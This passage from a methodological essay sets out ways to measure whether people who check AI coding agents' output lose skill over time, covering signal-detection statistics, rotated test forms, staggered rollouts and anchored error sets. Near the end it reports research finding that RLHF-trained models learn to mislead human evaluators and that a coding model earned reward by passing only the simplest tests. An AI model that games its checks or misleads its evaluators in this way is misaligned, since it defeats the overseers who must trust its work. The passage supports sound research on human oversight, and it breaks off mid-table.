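A study without clean cases can't measure sensitivity. A hit rate of 66 percent gives a d′ of 2.74 if the reviewer objects to 1 percent of clean changes and a d′ of 0 if she objects to 66 percent of them.

Perfect scores also cause a problem because they make d′ infinite. If a reviewer raises no false alarms on 20 clean cases, the formula includes z(0%), which is minus infinity. A hit rate of 100 percent gives plus infinity. With so few cases, a perfect score usually reflects luck as well as skill, so researchers adjust the counts. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of flawed and clean cases. A reviewer with 15 hits on 20 flawed cases and no false alarms on 20 clean ones then has rates of 15.5/21 and 0.5/21, which give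 a d′ of 2.62.

An older rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared this rule with the log-linear correction in simulations. When the true d′ was 3 and the false-alarm rate was 5 percent, tests of 100 trials gave an average d′ of 3.12 with the older rule and 2.98 with the log-linear correction. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, and its average estimate was always too low, whereas the older rule's could be too high or too low.

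Either correction can create a false decline if the number of cases changes between tests. Under the log-linear rule, a reviewer with no false alarms is assigned a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent on 100 clean cases but 2.4 percent on 20. If a company shortened its test this way, the change in the false-alarm rate alone would lower a perfect reviewer's d′ by about 0.6. In every test, the researcher should use the same numbers of flawed and clean cases and apply the same correction to all reviewers, including those without perfect scores.

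### Unequal curves and pooled reviewers

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Flawed changes may vary more than clean ones, because some errors are glaring and others subtle. Suppose the clean curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the flawed curve has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A reviewer who sets her cut-off at 1 gets 75 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.67. If she raises the cut-off to 2, she gets 50 percent hits and 2.3 percent false alarms, and her d′ rises to 2.00, so she appears more skilled when she has only become more reluctant to object.

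Confidence ratings can show whether the curves are equally wide, which plain yes-or-no answers can't. The reviewer rates each change from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly flawed). The researcher treats every rating above 1 as an objection and calculates the hit and false-alarm rates, then does the same for every rating above 2, and so on up to 5. This gives five pairs of rates, as if the reviewer had taken the test with five different cut-offs. If the curves are equally wide, a plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) is a line with a slope of 1. In the example, the slope is 0.67.

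When the slope clearly differs from 1, the researcher can report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve instead of d′:

area = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

The intercept is the line's value where the false-alarm z is 0, and Φ turns z, a position on the bell curve, back into a percentage. The area estimates how often the reviewer would find a flawed change more suspicious than a clean one. In the example, it is 87 percent wherever she puts her cut-off. Hautus notes that ratings also reduce the need for corrections, because the researcher can merge neighbouring ratings when one of them would produce a rate of 0 or 100 percent.

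Average confidence is a poor measure of skill, though. In the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice became less confident in their first answers as the AI deteriorated, even though those answers were no less accurate. The ratings are useful here because they show whether a reviewer suspects flawed changes more than clean ones, even if she becomes less sure of everything.

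Pooling reviewers' answers can also lower the measured d′. Suppose two reviewers each have a d′ of 2. One rarely objects and has a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent. The other objects readily and has rates of 97.7 and 50 percent. If they judge equal numbers of cases, pooling their answers gives rates of about 74 and 26 percent, and so a d′ of 1.28. A team whose members began with similar criteria and later drifted apart could therefore seem to lose sensitivity even though nobody had become worse at detecting errors.

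Stanislaw and Todorov accept pooling data across people only when their sensitivity and criteria are comparable. Researchers can instead calculate d′ for each reviewer and average the scores, but individual scores from a short test are imprecise. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models, which estimate individual differences and the group average together.

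### Low effort that looks like lost sensitivity

Even a correctly calculated d′ can fall without any loss of skill. Suppose the reviewer who started with 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms keeps her skill but approves a quarter of the changes without reading them. Her hit rate drops to 60 percent and her false-alarm rate to 15 percent, so her d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.29, almost as low as in result B. This happens because the formula assumes that she judged every change in the same way.

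Time records can expose such approvals. If a quarter of her reviews now take under thirty seconds, the researcher can check whether most of the additional misses come from those reviews. But speed alone doesn't show that someone is careless. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw a bare recommendation averaged 29 seconds per puzzle and those who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 49, but their sensitivity did not differ significantly.

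A more direct check is to pay for accuracy. At each test date, the researcher can randomly choose half the reviewers to receive a bonus for every correct decision, including correct acceptances of clean changes. A bonus only for catching errors would encourage them to object to everything. If d′ has fallen among reviewers without the bonus but not among those with it, the first group is probably making less effort. If it has fallen equally in both groups, low effort is a less likely explanation, as long as the bonus is large enough to matter to someone on an engineer's salary.

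## Repeating the test over months and years

A single test can't show deskilling, because a payment reviewer who scores badly today may never have scored better. Her employer has to test her before she starts to rely on a new tool and again afterwards, then rule out other reasons for a change in her score.

### The sequence of tests

The study begins with a baseline test of unaided checking. A company whose engineers already use a coding agent has missed the chance to test them before they had any AI, but it can still take a baseline before it adds an automated checker. Later tests will then show what reviewers lose from that point on. Two baseline tests a few weeks apart are better than one. Reviewers forget little in that time, so an improvement between the tests shows how much they gain just from knowing the test.

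Later tests need errors that are new to the reviewers but as hard to find as the earlier ones. Experts can't reliably judge whether two sets of errors are equally hard, so the researcher prepares several versions of the test, each with the same number of errors of each type, and rotates them among equal groups of reviewers.

| | Baseline | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Form A | Form B | Form C |
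| Group 2 | Form B | Form C | Form A |
| Group 3 | Form C | Form A | Form B |

When groups take the forms in rotation, a harder form B lowers the average by the same amount at every date. Trattner (2026) recommends this kind of rotation in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a protocol for testing what people can still judge without AI. Trattner warns that a difference between scores on two unmatched sets of items doesn't measure learning or skill loss. Rotation works only if reviewers don't tell other groups about the cases, because Group 1 will have seen form A two years before Group 2 takes it.

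Between tests, the company records how many changes each reviewer checked without AI, how often she diagnosed a fault herself, and what training she completed. This record-keeping is easy to neglect. Gan and Gan describe how the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator could not determine how often they did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. A company can measure the disagreement rate continuously, but it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers get worse.

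The last step is to retest reviewers after some of them resume practice. If scores have fallen after two years, the company can randomly choose half of the reviewers to spend an hour a day checking changes without the automated checker, then test everyone a month later. If only the reviewers who practised recover, lack of practice is a likely cause of the decline. If both halves recover equally, the cause was probably something that affected everyone at the time of the earlier test, such as a heavy workload. If reviewers return to their old scores on the first morning of practice, they had probably stopped looking carefully rather than forgotten what to look for.

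### A month of judging news with AI

The study that comes closest to this sequence is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), in which people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged four new items alone. Half the items were fake.

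The chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But on new items judged after the discussion, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on items judged before using the chatbot fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. MIT's news article about the study, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, reports that participants got worse at detecting misinformation on their own, which describes the scores after the discussion but leaves out the scores before it.

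If participants had lost a skill, their scores should have fallen both before and after the discussion. Rani and colleagues infer from the smaller fall that participants partly recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependency or fatigue caused at least part of the decline after AI use.

Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the decline that Rani and colleagues found, because the unaided items always came last in a 40-minute session. Trattner describes an experiment with a similar weakness. Participants judged their first four claims with AI help and their last four without it, and in one group accuracy dropped from 88.6 to 69.2 percent. Some of that drop could be tiredness, so Trattner recommends randomizing which items come with help. But Rani and colleagues put the unaided items last in week 0 too. Fatigue can therefore explain the decline over four weeks only if people tired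 sooner or made less effort by the third session, as they might in a repetitive online task.

The other possibility is that brief use of AI makes people worse at working alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This effect would also have been present in week 0, so it could explain the later decline only if it grew. There is some sign that it did, since the share of participants' messages agreeing with the chatbot in the month-long study, measured by keywords, rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent.

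The two unaided results may be consistent, however. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change before the discussion runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so that decline could be as large as the one after the discussion. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, which could easily be chance given the uncertainty in each. With four items per person before each discussion and four after it, the study couldn't settle whether people recovered between sessions.

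After the discussion, accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more willing to believe what they saw, they would have judged more of the real items correctly. The pattern looks more like reduced sensitivity, though low effort can cause that too. The fakes in the last session may also have been harder to spot, since the researchers divided a pool of only 49 items among the three sessions.

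Even a clear decline in both unaided scores would be weak evidence of deskilling. Participants had about a dozen conversations with the chatbot in a month, which is unlikely to have replaced much of their ordinary practice at judging news. The study also had no group that took the same tests without AI, a limitation that Rani and colleagues acknowledge and Trattner also criticizes. People paid to judge news items in three sessions might have done worse by the third even without AI.

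The task also differed from checking an AI assistant's work. Participants judged whether news was real, although an AI had generated the fakes. Before the study, the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged. The chatbot was therefore nearly always right, so participants had little reason to practise catching its errors, and it was sensible for them to agree with it more often.

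### Other studies lasting weeks or longer

Very few studies published in 2025 and 2026 repeated a test of error detection over several weeks. None of the studies described here planted errors in AI output and tested the same reviewers both before they adopted a tool and months later.

Trattner summarises one of the few experiments with a delayed test, in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw evidence and had to commit to a judgement before the AI answered, and others practised with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims without an AI answer. The researchers did not detect an advantage for seeing the evidence first over seeing the answer first. Trattner points out that the experiment can't show skill loss, because the claims differed between the two dates and no group went without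 practice. Even a clear difference between the groups could have meant that both had improved, one more than the other.

Longer studies have measured things other than the ability to detect errors. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff three times over six months. Participants solved four mathematical problems and, if they had used ChatGPT, said whether they could prove that its solution was correct. That question measures confidence in checking, and a confident person can still miss an error. The number of participants went from 21 to 36 to 23 as people left and others joined, so a change in results between surveys could reflect a change in who took part.

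*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers for 28 months, starting before most of them used AI. That length and starting point would suit a study of deskilling, but the paper examines how the work changed, especially in code review. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers answered questions twice, about six months apart. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" half a year earlier, and another reported spending more time on verification. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant, and studied what the work was like for them.

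Studies with planted errors, by contrast, tend to be short. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave deliberately faulty AI code to 917 programming students, far more people than most such experiments include, but the study consisted of a single assignment, due within a week.

Reviews of the research describe the same gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study, with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after exposure to AI. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) criticises research on people working with AI for relying on short laboratory studies, when deskilling may take months or years to appear. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how checking an AI's answers affects what people remember, has a similar gap because it holds existing skill constant.

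### Introducing the checker in random order

Gan and Gan propose a study that would fill much of this gap. A company would give an automated checker to its teams one after another, in random order, until every team has it (a stepped-wedge design). The researcher would measure everyone's skill before the first team receives the checker, then repeatedly test all the teams with the checker switched off.

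Suppose a company divides its teams into three groups, which all catch 70 percent of planted errors at the start. A growing workload lowers every group's catch rate by 2 percentage points every six months, and each six months with the checker lowers it by another 4. Group 1 receives the checker right after the baseline test, Group 2 after the six-month test, and Group 3 after the twelve-month test.

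| | Baseline | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Group 2 | 70% | 68% | 62% | 56% |
| Group 3 | 70% | 68% | 66% | 60% |

Group 1 fell by 6 points in the first six months, but Groups 2 and 3 fell by 2 points without the checker, so the checker accounts for only 4 of Group 1's 6 points. A before-and-after comparison of Group 1 alone would attribute all 6 to the checker. The Polish colonoscopy study could not compare groups this way because none of its centres kept working without AI while the mix of patients changed. More teams have the checker as time passes, so the analysis has to account for the date of each test. Otherwise, the researcher would mistake some of the effect of the workload for an effect of the checker.

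A comparison group can also reveal an effect that would otherwise look like no change. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), an analysis of developers' activity logs, the amount of debugging stayed stable among AI users but declined among non-users. However, those developers chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, a problem that random order prevents.

By the last test in the table, every team has the checker, so the researcher can compare only longer use with shorter use. To compare three years of use with none, the company would have to make some teams wait three years for the checker, which few managers would accept. Reviewers may also move between teams or help colleagues who don't have the checker yet. Gan and Gan therefore suggest randomising clusters of teams rather than single teams, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare.

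They write that the staggered rollout is designed to separate lost skill from changes in effort, changes in cases and general trends. Randomizing the rollout order does separate the checker's effect from trends that affect everyone. But if having a checker makes reviewers less careful even when it is off, that is also an effect of the checker, and the scores will combine it with any lost skill. Their proposal to randomly assign some teams extra training, to replace the practice they have lost, helps more with this problem. If the training prevents the decline, lost practice is a better explanation than lower effort, provided that the training doesn't also make people try harder.

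The study could also find that reviewers practised less but their unaided scores stayed stable. Gan and Gan would then conclude that the skill loss they assume may be weak for that task.

### Estimating how fast skill fades

With repeated scores and records of practice, a researcher can estimate the rate of loss. Gan and Gan use a simple equation:

next score = q × present score + what practice and training add

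The score is a reviewer's trained skill, calculated as the square of her unaided d′ minus the square of untrained people's unaided d′. The survival rate, q, is the share of that skill that remains after one period without practice.

In their illustration, q is 0.85, and the organisation with the middle checker has a trained skill of 2.46. Without practice, that skill would fall to 0.85 × 2.46 = 2.09 in the next period, a loss of 0.37. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, people would then catch about 45 percent of errors unaided, down from 50 percent. The organisation avoids this loss because its practice and training add 0.37 each period.

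The researcher estimates q by regression, fitting the equation to many pairs of successive scores and the records of practice. If the tests are two periods apart, the regression gives q squared, so a result of 0.72 means q is about 0.85. Gan and Gan chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has estimated q for people who check AI output.

Measurement error makes the estimate of q too low. Suppose no reviewer's skill changes between two tests. The first scores partly reflect luck, so high scores will still tend to fall and low scores to rise, through regression to the mean. The first score therefore predicts the second less well than true skill would, and the regression gives a q below 1.

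The size of the bias depends on how much of the variation in scores is luck:

estimated q = true q × variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + variance of the error)

If reviewers' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the test has a typical error of 0.8, a true q of 0.85 will appear as 0.85 × 1 / (1 + 0.64), or about 0.52. The company would conclude that reviewers lose almost half of their trained skill each period, when they actually lose 15 percent.

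Gan and Gan's remedy is to divide the cases in the first test into two halves, A and B, and score each half separately. In its simplest form, without the records of practice, the calculation is

q = covariance of the next score with half B / covariance of half A with half B

Covariance measures how much two scores rise and fall together across reviewers. A lucky guess in half A doesn't raise the score on half B, so on average luck doesn't affect either covariance. The method can't remove an influence on both halves, such as a bad night's sleep, so reviewers should take the halves on different days. Its estimates are also less precise because each half contains fewer cases.

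### How many cases a test needs

Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 when the hit rate is 50 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. The standard error of d′ squared is about 0.8, more than twice the loss of 0.37 that the researcher hopes to detect. A change between two tests includes the random error of both, so its standard error is about 1.1.

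Most of this uncertainty comes from the clean cases. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a reviewer objects to only about five of the 100 clean cases. One more false alarm lowers her d′ by 0.09, while one more hit raises it by about 0.025. With 400 clean cases, the standard error of d′ falls to 0.16, but the standard error of d′ squared is still about 0.5, and the test now has 500 cases.

Few reviewers could take even the smaller test, because 200 cases at fifteen minutes each take 50 hours, and most reviewers at a company have other work to do. By comparison, the 416 raters in the study by Shi and colleagues averaged about 86 judgements each.

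A company can instead average the results of many reviewers. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an average loss of 0.37, it would need about 70 reviewers to each take the 200-case test twice, which would take 7,000 hours in total. Waiting longer between tests helps much more. After five periods without practice, the loss in the model would be about 1.4, and a handful of reviewers would be enough. A team of 15 reviewers who judged 20 flawed and 20 clean cases at each date could reliably detect a decline only if their hit rate fell from 50 percent to below about 30 percent. All these figures assume that everyone loses skill at the same rate, so a real study would need more people. A small company that finds no significant decline has therefore learned very little about whether its reviewers are losing skill.

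An average doesn't show which reviewers have declined. An average loss of 0.37 could mean that everyone lost a little, or that most kept their skill and a few lost most of theirs. To find out whether a particular engineer can still approve payment changes, a manager needs to give that engineer a long test.

Averaging also doesn't remove measurement errors that all reviewers share. Suppose 70 people judge the same 20 flawed changes, and one of the flaws resembles an incident that the whole company discussed last month. Everyone's score will rise, and testing another 70 people won't correct this. Trattner notes that adding judgements can't fully make up for having too few different items. Researchers should therefore give reviewers different cases where they can, instead of collecting more answers to the same ones.

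### Reviewers who learn, remember or leave

Repeated tests can hide a loss of skill by giving people practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who never asked for AI improved substantially between the first and last stages. If reviewers gain 5 points because they are familiar with the test and lose 5 because they are out of practice, their scores won't change.

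Feedback adds to the problem. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people changed how much they relied on an AI adviser as they received more feedback on their answers. In a second experiment, without feedback, reliance did not change with repeated exposure. Withholding results until the study ends therefore limits what reviewers learn about the agent's reliability, although they may still get better at the task. In a study that lasts years, the researcher has to weigh this benefit against the need to correct false beliefs that could cause harm.

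To measure how much reviewers learn from the tests, the researcher can randomly assign some of them to take only the first and last tests. Trattner recommends a similar split. If reviewers who took every test do better on the last one than this group, the tests have served as practice. The company would benefit from that practice, but the scores of the frequently tested group would then understate how much skill people lose in ordinary work.

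Reviewers may also remember particular cases. Radiology studies often show the same images twice, with a gap between viewings so that readers forget them. The gap was six weeks in *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* and two weeks in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, which acknowledges that readers may have recognised some lesions. An error that involves a story, such as customers paying twice, is probably easier to remember than one scan among hundreds. If the researcher has to reuse a case, she can ask reviewers afterwards whether they recognised it, then calculate the scores with and without the recognised cases.

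Dropout can turn a decline into an apparent improvement. Suppose ten strong reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors and ten weaker ones catch 50 percent, for an average of 65 percent. A year later, everyone's detection rate has fallen by 5 percentage points, but six of the weaker reviewers have left the study because they found the test discouraging. The remaining fourteen average about 66 percent, slightly more than the original twenty did.

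Comparing each person only with her own earlier score solves this problem in the example because everyone declined equally. The comparison can still mislead when the people who leave are those who declined most. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, so more than a third are missing from the results. A study should report the baseline scores of those who left and calculate how much the result would change if they had declined more than those who stayed. A company can also ask reviewers who are leaving to take one last test.

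Staff turnover can produce the opposite error, making skill appear to fall when nobody has lost any. If five of twenty reviewers with an average hit rate of 70 percent retire, and the company replaces them with graduates who average 50 percent, the team's average falls to 65. If the graduates learned to program with an agent writing most of their code, never-skilling may explain their lower scores. The company has still become worse at catching errors, and Gan and Gan count departures as a loss of the organisation's skill and experienced hires as a gain. The researcher should therefore report one result for the people who took every test and another for everyone who was reviewing code on each date.

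## Separating a decline in reviewers from errors that are harder to spot

Suppose the payment reviewers catch 70 percent of planted errors at the baseline and 46 percent a year later. To keep the test realistic, the researcher based each set of errors on mistakes the coding agent was making at the time. The reviewers may have become worse at checking, but the company also switched to a newer agent during the year, and the reviewers might have missed its mistakes just as often at the baseline.

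### Why more data doesn't settle it

A model from educational testing makes the problem precise. In the Rasch model, which *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning* (2015) uses to analyse test questions, a person's chance of solving a question depends only on the difference between her ability and the question's difficulty. For planted errors, this becomes

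log-odds of noticing = reviewer's ability − error's difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of noticing the error divided by the chance of missing it. A hit rate of 70 percent gives ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, and 46 percent gives ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16, a fall of 1.01. Any of these combinations would produce it:

| Change in ability | Change in difficulty |
|---|---|
| −1.01 | 0 |
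| −0.50 | +0.51 |
| 0 | +1.01 |
| +0.50 | +1.51 |

In the last row, the reviewers have become better at checking, but the errors have become harder even faster.

Testing more reviewers would measure the 1.01 more precisely without showing how to divide it. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) describes the same obstacle in comparing two groups of people on one test. However many people take the test, a researcher can add a constant to one group's ability, adjust the question difficulties to match, and predict exactly the same answers. She can remove the ambiguity if she knows of one question that is equally hard for both groups. To compare reviewers at two dates, she needs an error that is equally hard to spot at both.

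### Four remedies and their assumptions

The researcher can keep the errors the same, test the same reviewers on old and new errors together, or bring in people who haven't used the AI.

| Remedy | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the baseline errors unchanged (a frozen error set) | How much the reviewers have changed | Nobody has learned the answers, and the errors are as hard to spot as before |
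| Give the frozen set and a current error set on the same day | How much harder the new errors are for these reviewers | The researcher chose both sets in the same way |
| Test a reference group that doesn't use the AI | How much scores change without exposure to it | The two groups would otherwise have changed alike |
| Carry some errors over from each test to the next | How much the reviewers changed between tests, and how hard the new errors are | The shared errors keep their difficulty from one test to the next |

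Evaluators can easily choose the two sets differently by accident. Suppose the baseline errors came from a random sample of the agent's output and the current ones from customer complaints. Reviewers had already missed every error that led to a complaint, so the current set would be harder even if the agent hadn't changed. Each set also needs its own clean cases, because reviewers may find one agent's correct code more suspicious than the other's. If they wrongly object to 10 percent of the older agent's clean changes and 20 percent of the newer agent's, comparing hit rates alone would understate how much harder it is to tell the new errors from sound work.

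A random rollout provides a reference group until every team has the tool. Without a random rollout, the company might use a team whose client forbids AI-written code. That team may differ in other ways, and its members may find the current errors hard to spot only because they are unfamiliar with the agent's style, so they should first practise on some unscored examples.

Exam boards make papers from different years comparable by repeating some questions, and a company can do the same with planted errors. Suppose each test contains ten errors from the previous test and ten new ones. Reviewers catch 70 percent of one group of ten errors at the baseline and 58 percent of the same group a year later, so their ability has fallen by 0.52 in log-odds. In that second test they catch 46 percent of the new errors, which are therefore 0.48 harder than the old ones. In the third test, a year after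 the second, they catch 43 percent of those newer errors. Their ability has fallen by another 0.12, for a total of 0.64 over the two years, and no error had to stay in use for more than a year.

Measurement errors accumulate along this chain. If each link has a random error of 0.2, the total after four links has a random error of about 0.4. A bias grows faster. If reviewers find every repeated error 0.1 easier to spot because they half remember it, the researcher will underestimate the decline by 0.1 at each link and by 0.4 after four.

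### A worked example with two groups

The payment company could combine three of these remedies. Two comparable groups of reviewers take the same unaided baseline test. One group then works with the agent and its automated checker for a year, while the other does not. At the end of the year, both groups judge the baseline errors again, mixed with a set of current errors, on the same day. In this example, both groups wrongly object to 10 percent of clean cases in every test.

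| | Baseline | Frozen errors, one year later | Current errors, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the AI | 70% (d′ 1.81) | 58% (d′ 1.48) | 46% (d′ 1.18) |
| Not exposed | 70% (d′ 1.81) | 69% (d′ 1.78) | 57% (d′ 1.46) |

If the company had tested only the exposed group, with current errors each time, it would have seen a fall from 70 to 46 percent and might have blamed the reviewers for all 24 points. Only 12 of those points appeared on the frozen errors, which had not changed. The other 12 are the gap between old and new errors on the same day, when the reviewers' ability was the same for both. The fall in d′ is 0.62 (calculated from unrounded figures), of which 0.32 appeared on the frozen errors and 0.30 came from the harder ones.

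The unexposed group also finds the current errors harder, by 12 points or 0.32 in d′. This supports the view that the errors have changed, since these reviewers could not have lost practice by using the agent. Their d′ on the frozen errors fell by only 0.03, perhaps because of a heavier workload. Subtracting this from the exposed group's fall leaves about 0.29 linked to exposure, some of which may reflect lower effort rather than lost skill.

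Since both groups scored 70 percent at baseline, the difference between their d′ on current errors, 0.28, gives a second estimate of how much exposure reduced d′. It is reassuringly close to the first estimate, 0.29. A large gap between the two would have meant that exposure affected the detection of old and new errors differently.

A real study of this size would give much less certain answers. With 15 reviewers in each group and 20 errors in each set, the exposed group's extra fall of 11 points on frozen errors would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 22 points, even if every judgement were independent. The choice of errors also makes the comparison between sets less certain. If hit rates for individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, two random sets of 20 errors from the same agent will typically differ by about 6 points. A company therefore needs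 many different errors to tell whether its agent's errors have become harder to spot.

### Frozen errors that leak or go out of date

Frozen errors become easier to catch if reviewers remember them or hear about them from colleagues, and this can hide a decline. To measure the effect, the researcher can split the frozen set in half. At the baseline, a randomly chosen half of the reviewers judge one half of the set, and the rest judge the other. A year later, everyone judges both. If they catch 64 percent of the errors they have seen before and 58 percent of those they haven't, familiarity adds about 6 points, and the researcher should use the 58 percent figure to check for a decline.

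AI tools can learn the errors too. If the payment company publishes its frozen set, a later version of the automated checker may have trained on it and will flag errors it would otherwise miss. Reviewers' aided scores will then rise even if neither the reviewers nor the checker has become better at finding errors in new work. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a study of how AI models' errors change as the models improve, released its data in a password-protected file to prevent automated web scraping. The company also has to keep its test cases out of any code store that the agent can read.

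Frozen errors can also go out of date. Suppose the old agent often called functions that didn't exist, and the new one never does. A sensible reviewer stops looking up every function and spends the time on currency conversions instead. Her score on the frozen set falls because she has adapted to the work. If she can still find a nonexistent function when asked to look for one, she hasn't lost the skill. The researcher can check this by adding a few frozen cases after the main test and telling reviewers which kinds of mistake the old agent made. Experts can also mark which frozen errors the current agent still produces, so that the researcher can report results for those separately.

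Old code may also look dated. A reviewer who sees a library version the company abandoned last year may guess that the case is part of the test and read it more carefully. If the frozen clean cases come from the same period, this extra suspicion should also cause false alarms on them.

Exposure might even improve detection of current errors while worsening detection of old ones. Suppose the exposed group in the example had caught 62 percent of the current errors instead of 46. It would then have scored 11 points below the unexposed group on frozen errors and 5 points above it on current ones. No single measure of ability could describe this result. Gan and Gan suggest treating distinct skills as separate detection tasks, each with its own required level and rate of loss. The company would care most about current errors while it keeps the new agent, but the old ones would matter again if it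 moved to a cheaper model that still made them.

### Errors that become harder for one group only

An average fall on the frozen set can hide a large change in how often reviewers catch one kind of error. For example, if the automated checker flags every missing check for empty values, the people who use it might stop looking for them. In educational testing, a question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

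Suppose the researcher compares how much each group's log-odds of noticing fell on five frozen errors. The exposed group's fell by 0.2 more than the unexposed group's on four of them, and by 1.4 more on the missing check for empty values. Two explanations fit these results equally well. The more natural one is that exposed reviewers lost 0.2 in general ability and the missing check also became 1.2 harder for them to notice. The other is that they lost 1.4 in general ability and the other four errors became 1.2 easier for them. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a methodological review, illustrates this ambiguity with a different five-question example.

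To choose between the two interpretations, the researcher needs an anchor, an error that she assumes has not changed in difficulty for one group relative to the other. She would reach the natural interpretation if she used any of the first four errors as the anchor, and the alternative if she used the missing check. She could instead assume that only a few errors have changed in this way, which also favours the natural interpretation but is still an assumption about the errors.

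Even without an anchor, she can conclude that the missing check became 1.2 harder, relative to the other four errors, for the exposed group than for the unexposed group. This holds whichever interpretation is right. The review adds that finding no such difference doesn't prove that nothing changed. If all five errors had become harder by the same amount for the exposed reviewers, the result would look exactly like a general loss of ability.

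*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) tests individual questions by estimating each one's difficulty separately for the two groups, then dividing the difference by its standard error. Which questions appear to have changed depends strongly on the choice of anchor, a question assumed to work the same way in both groups. The paper uses an anchor for which there was good reason to expect this, then compares the result with that from an anchor selected by a statistical rule. As anchors, the payment company could use errors that neither the agent nor the checker has helped anyone with, such as refunds that break an internal policy. It should name them before it sees the results, so that it can't choose the ones that support the conclusion it prefers.

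A small company can't apply this test to single errors. With 15 reviewers in each group, the difference between the two groups' changes on one error has a standard error of about 25 percentage points. Testing 20 errors separately would also produce about one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold. It makes more sense to compare whole classes of error, such as those the checker flags and those it doesn't.

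### Are AI errors becoming harder to spot?

The worked example assumed that a newer agent's errors are harder to catch. The usual evidence for this is two studies from 2024, which tested models that are now old.

Zhou and colleagues gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no usable answer). Larger models that developers had trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided questions much less, often giving plausible wrong answers instead. A reviewer sees at once when a response contains no answer, so this shift makes a model's failures harder to spot on average, even if no particular kind of wrong answer has become more convincing.

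In a separate part of the study, people recruited online judged whether models' responses were correct, and they often accepted wrong ones. Their mistakes were rare only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where answers are simple to check. They could tell which questions were harder but didn't reject more of the responses to them. Zhou and colleagues broke these results down by question difficulty, not model age, so the results don't show whether people were worse at judging newer models. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and the study excluded models that use tools or advanced reasoning techniques.

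Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made the comparison more directly. They compared the outputs of small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually by using a second model that imitates their ratings. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run with their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

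The table covers only questions that both versions got wrong. In the programming task, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for human approval.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
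| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

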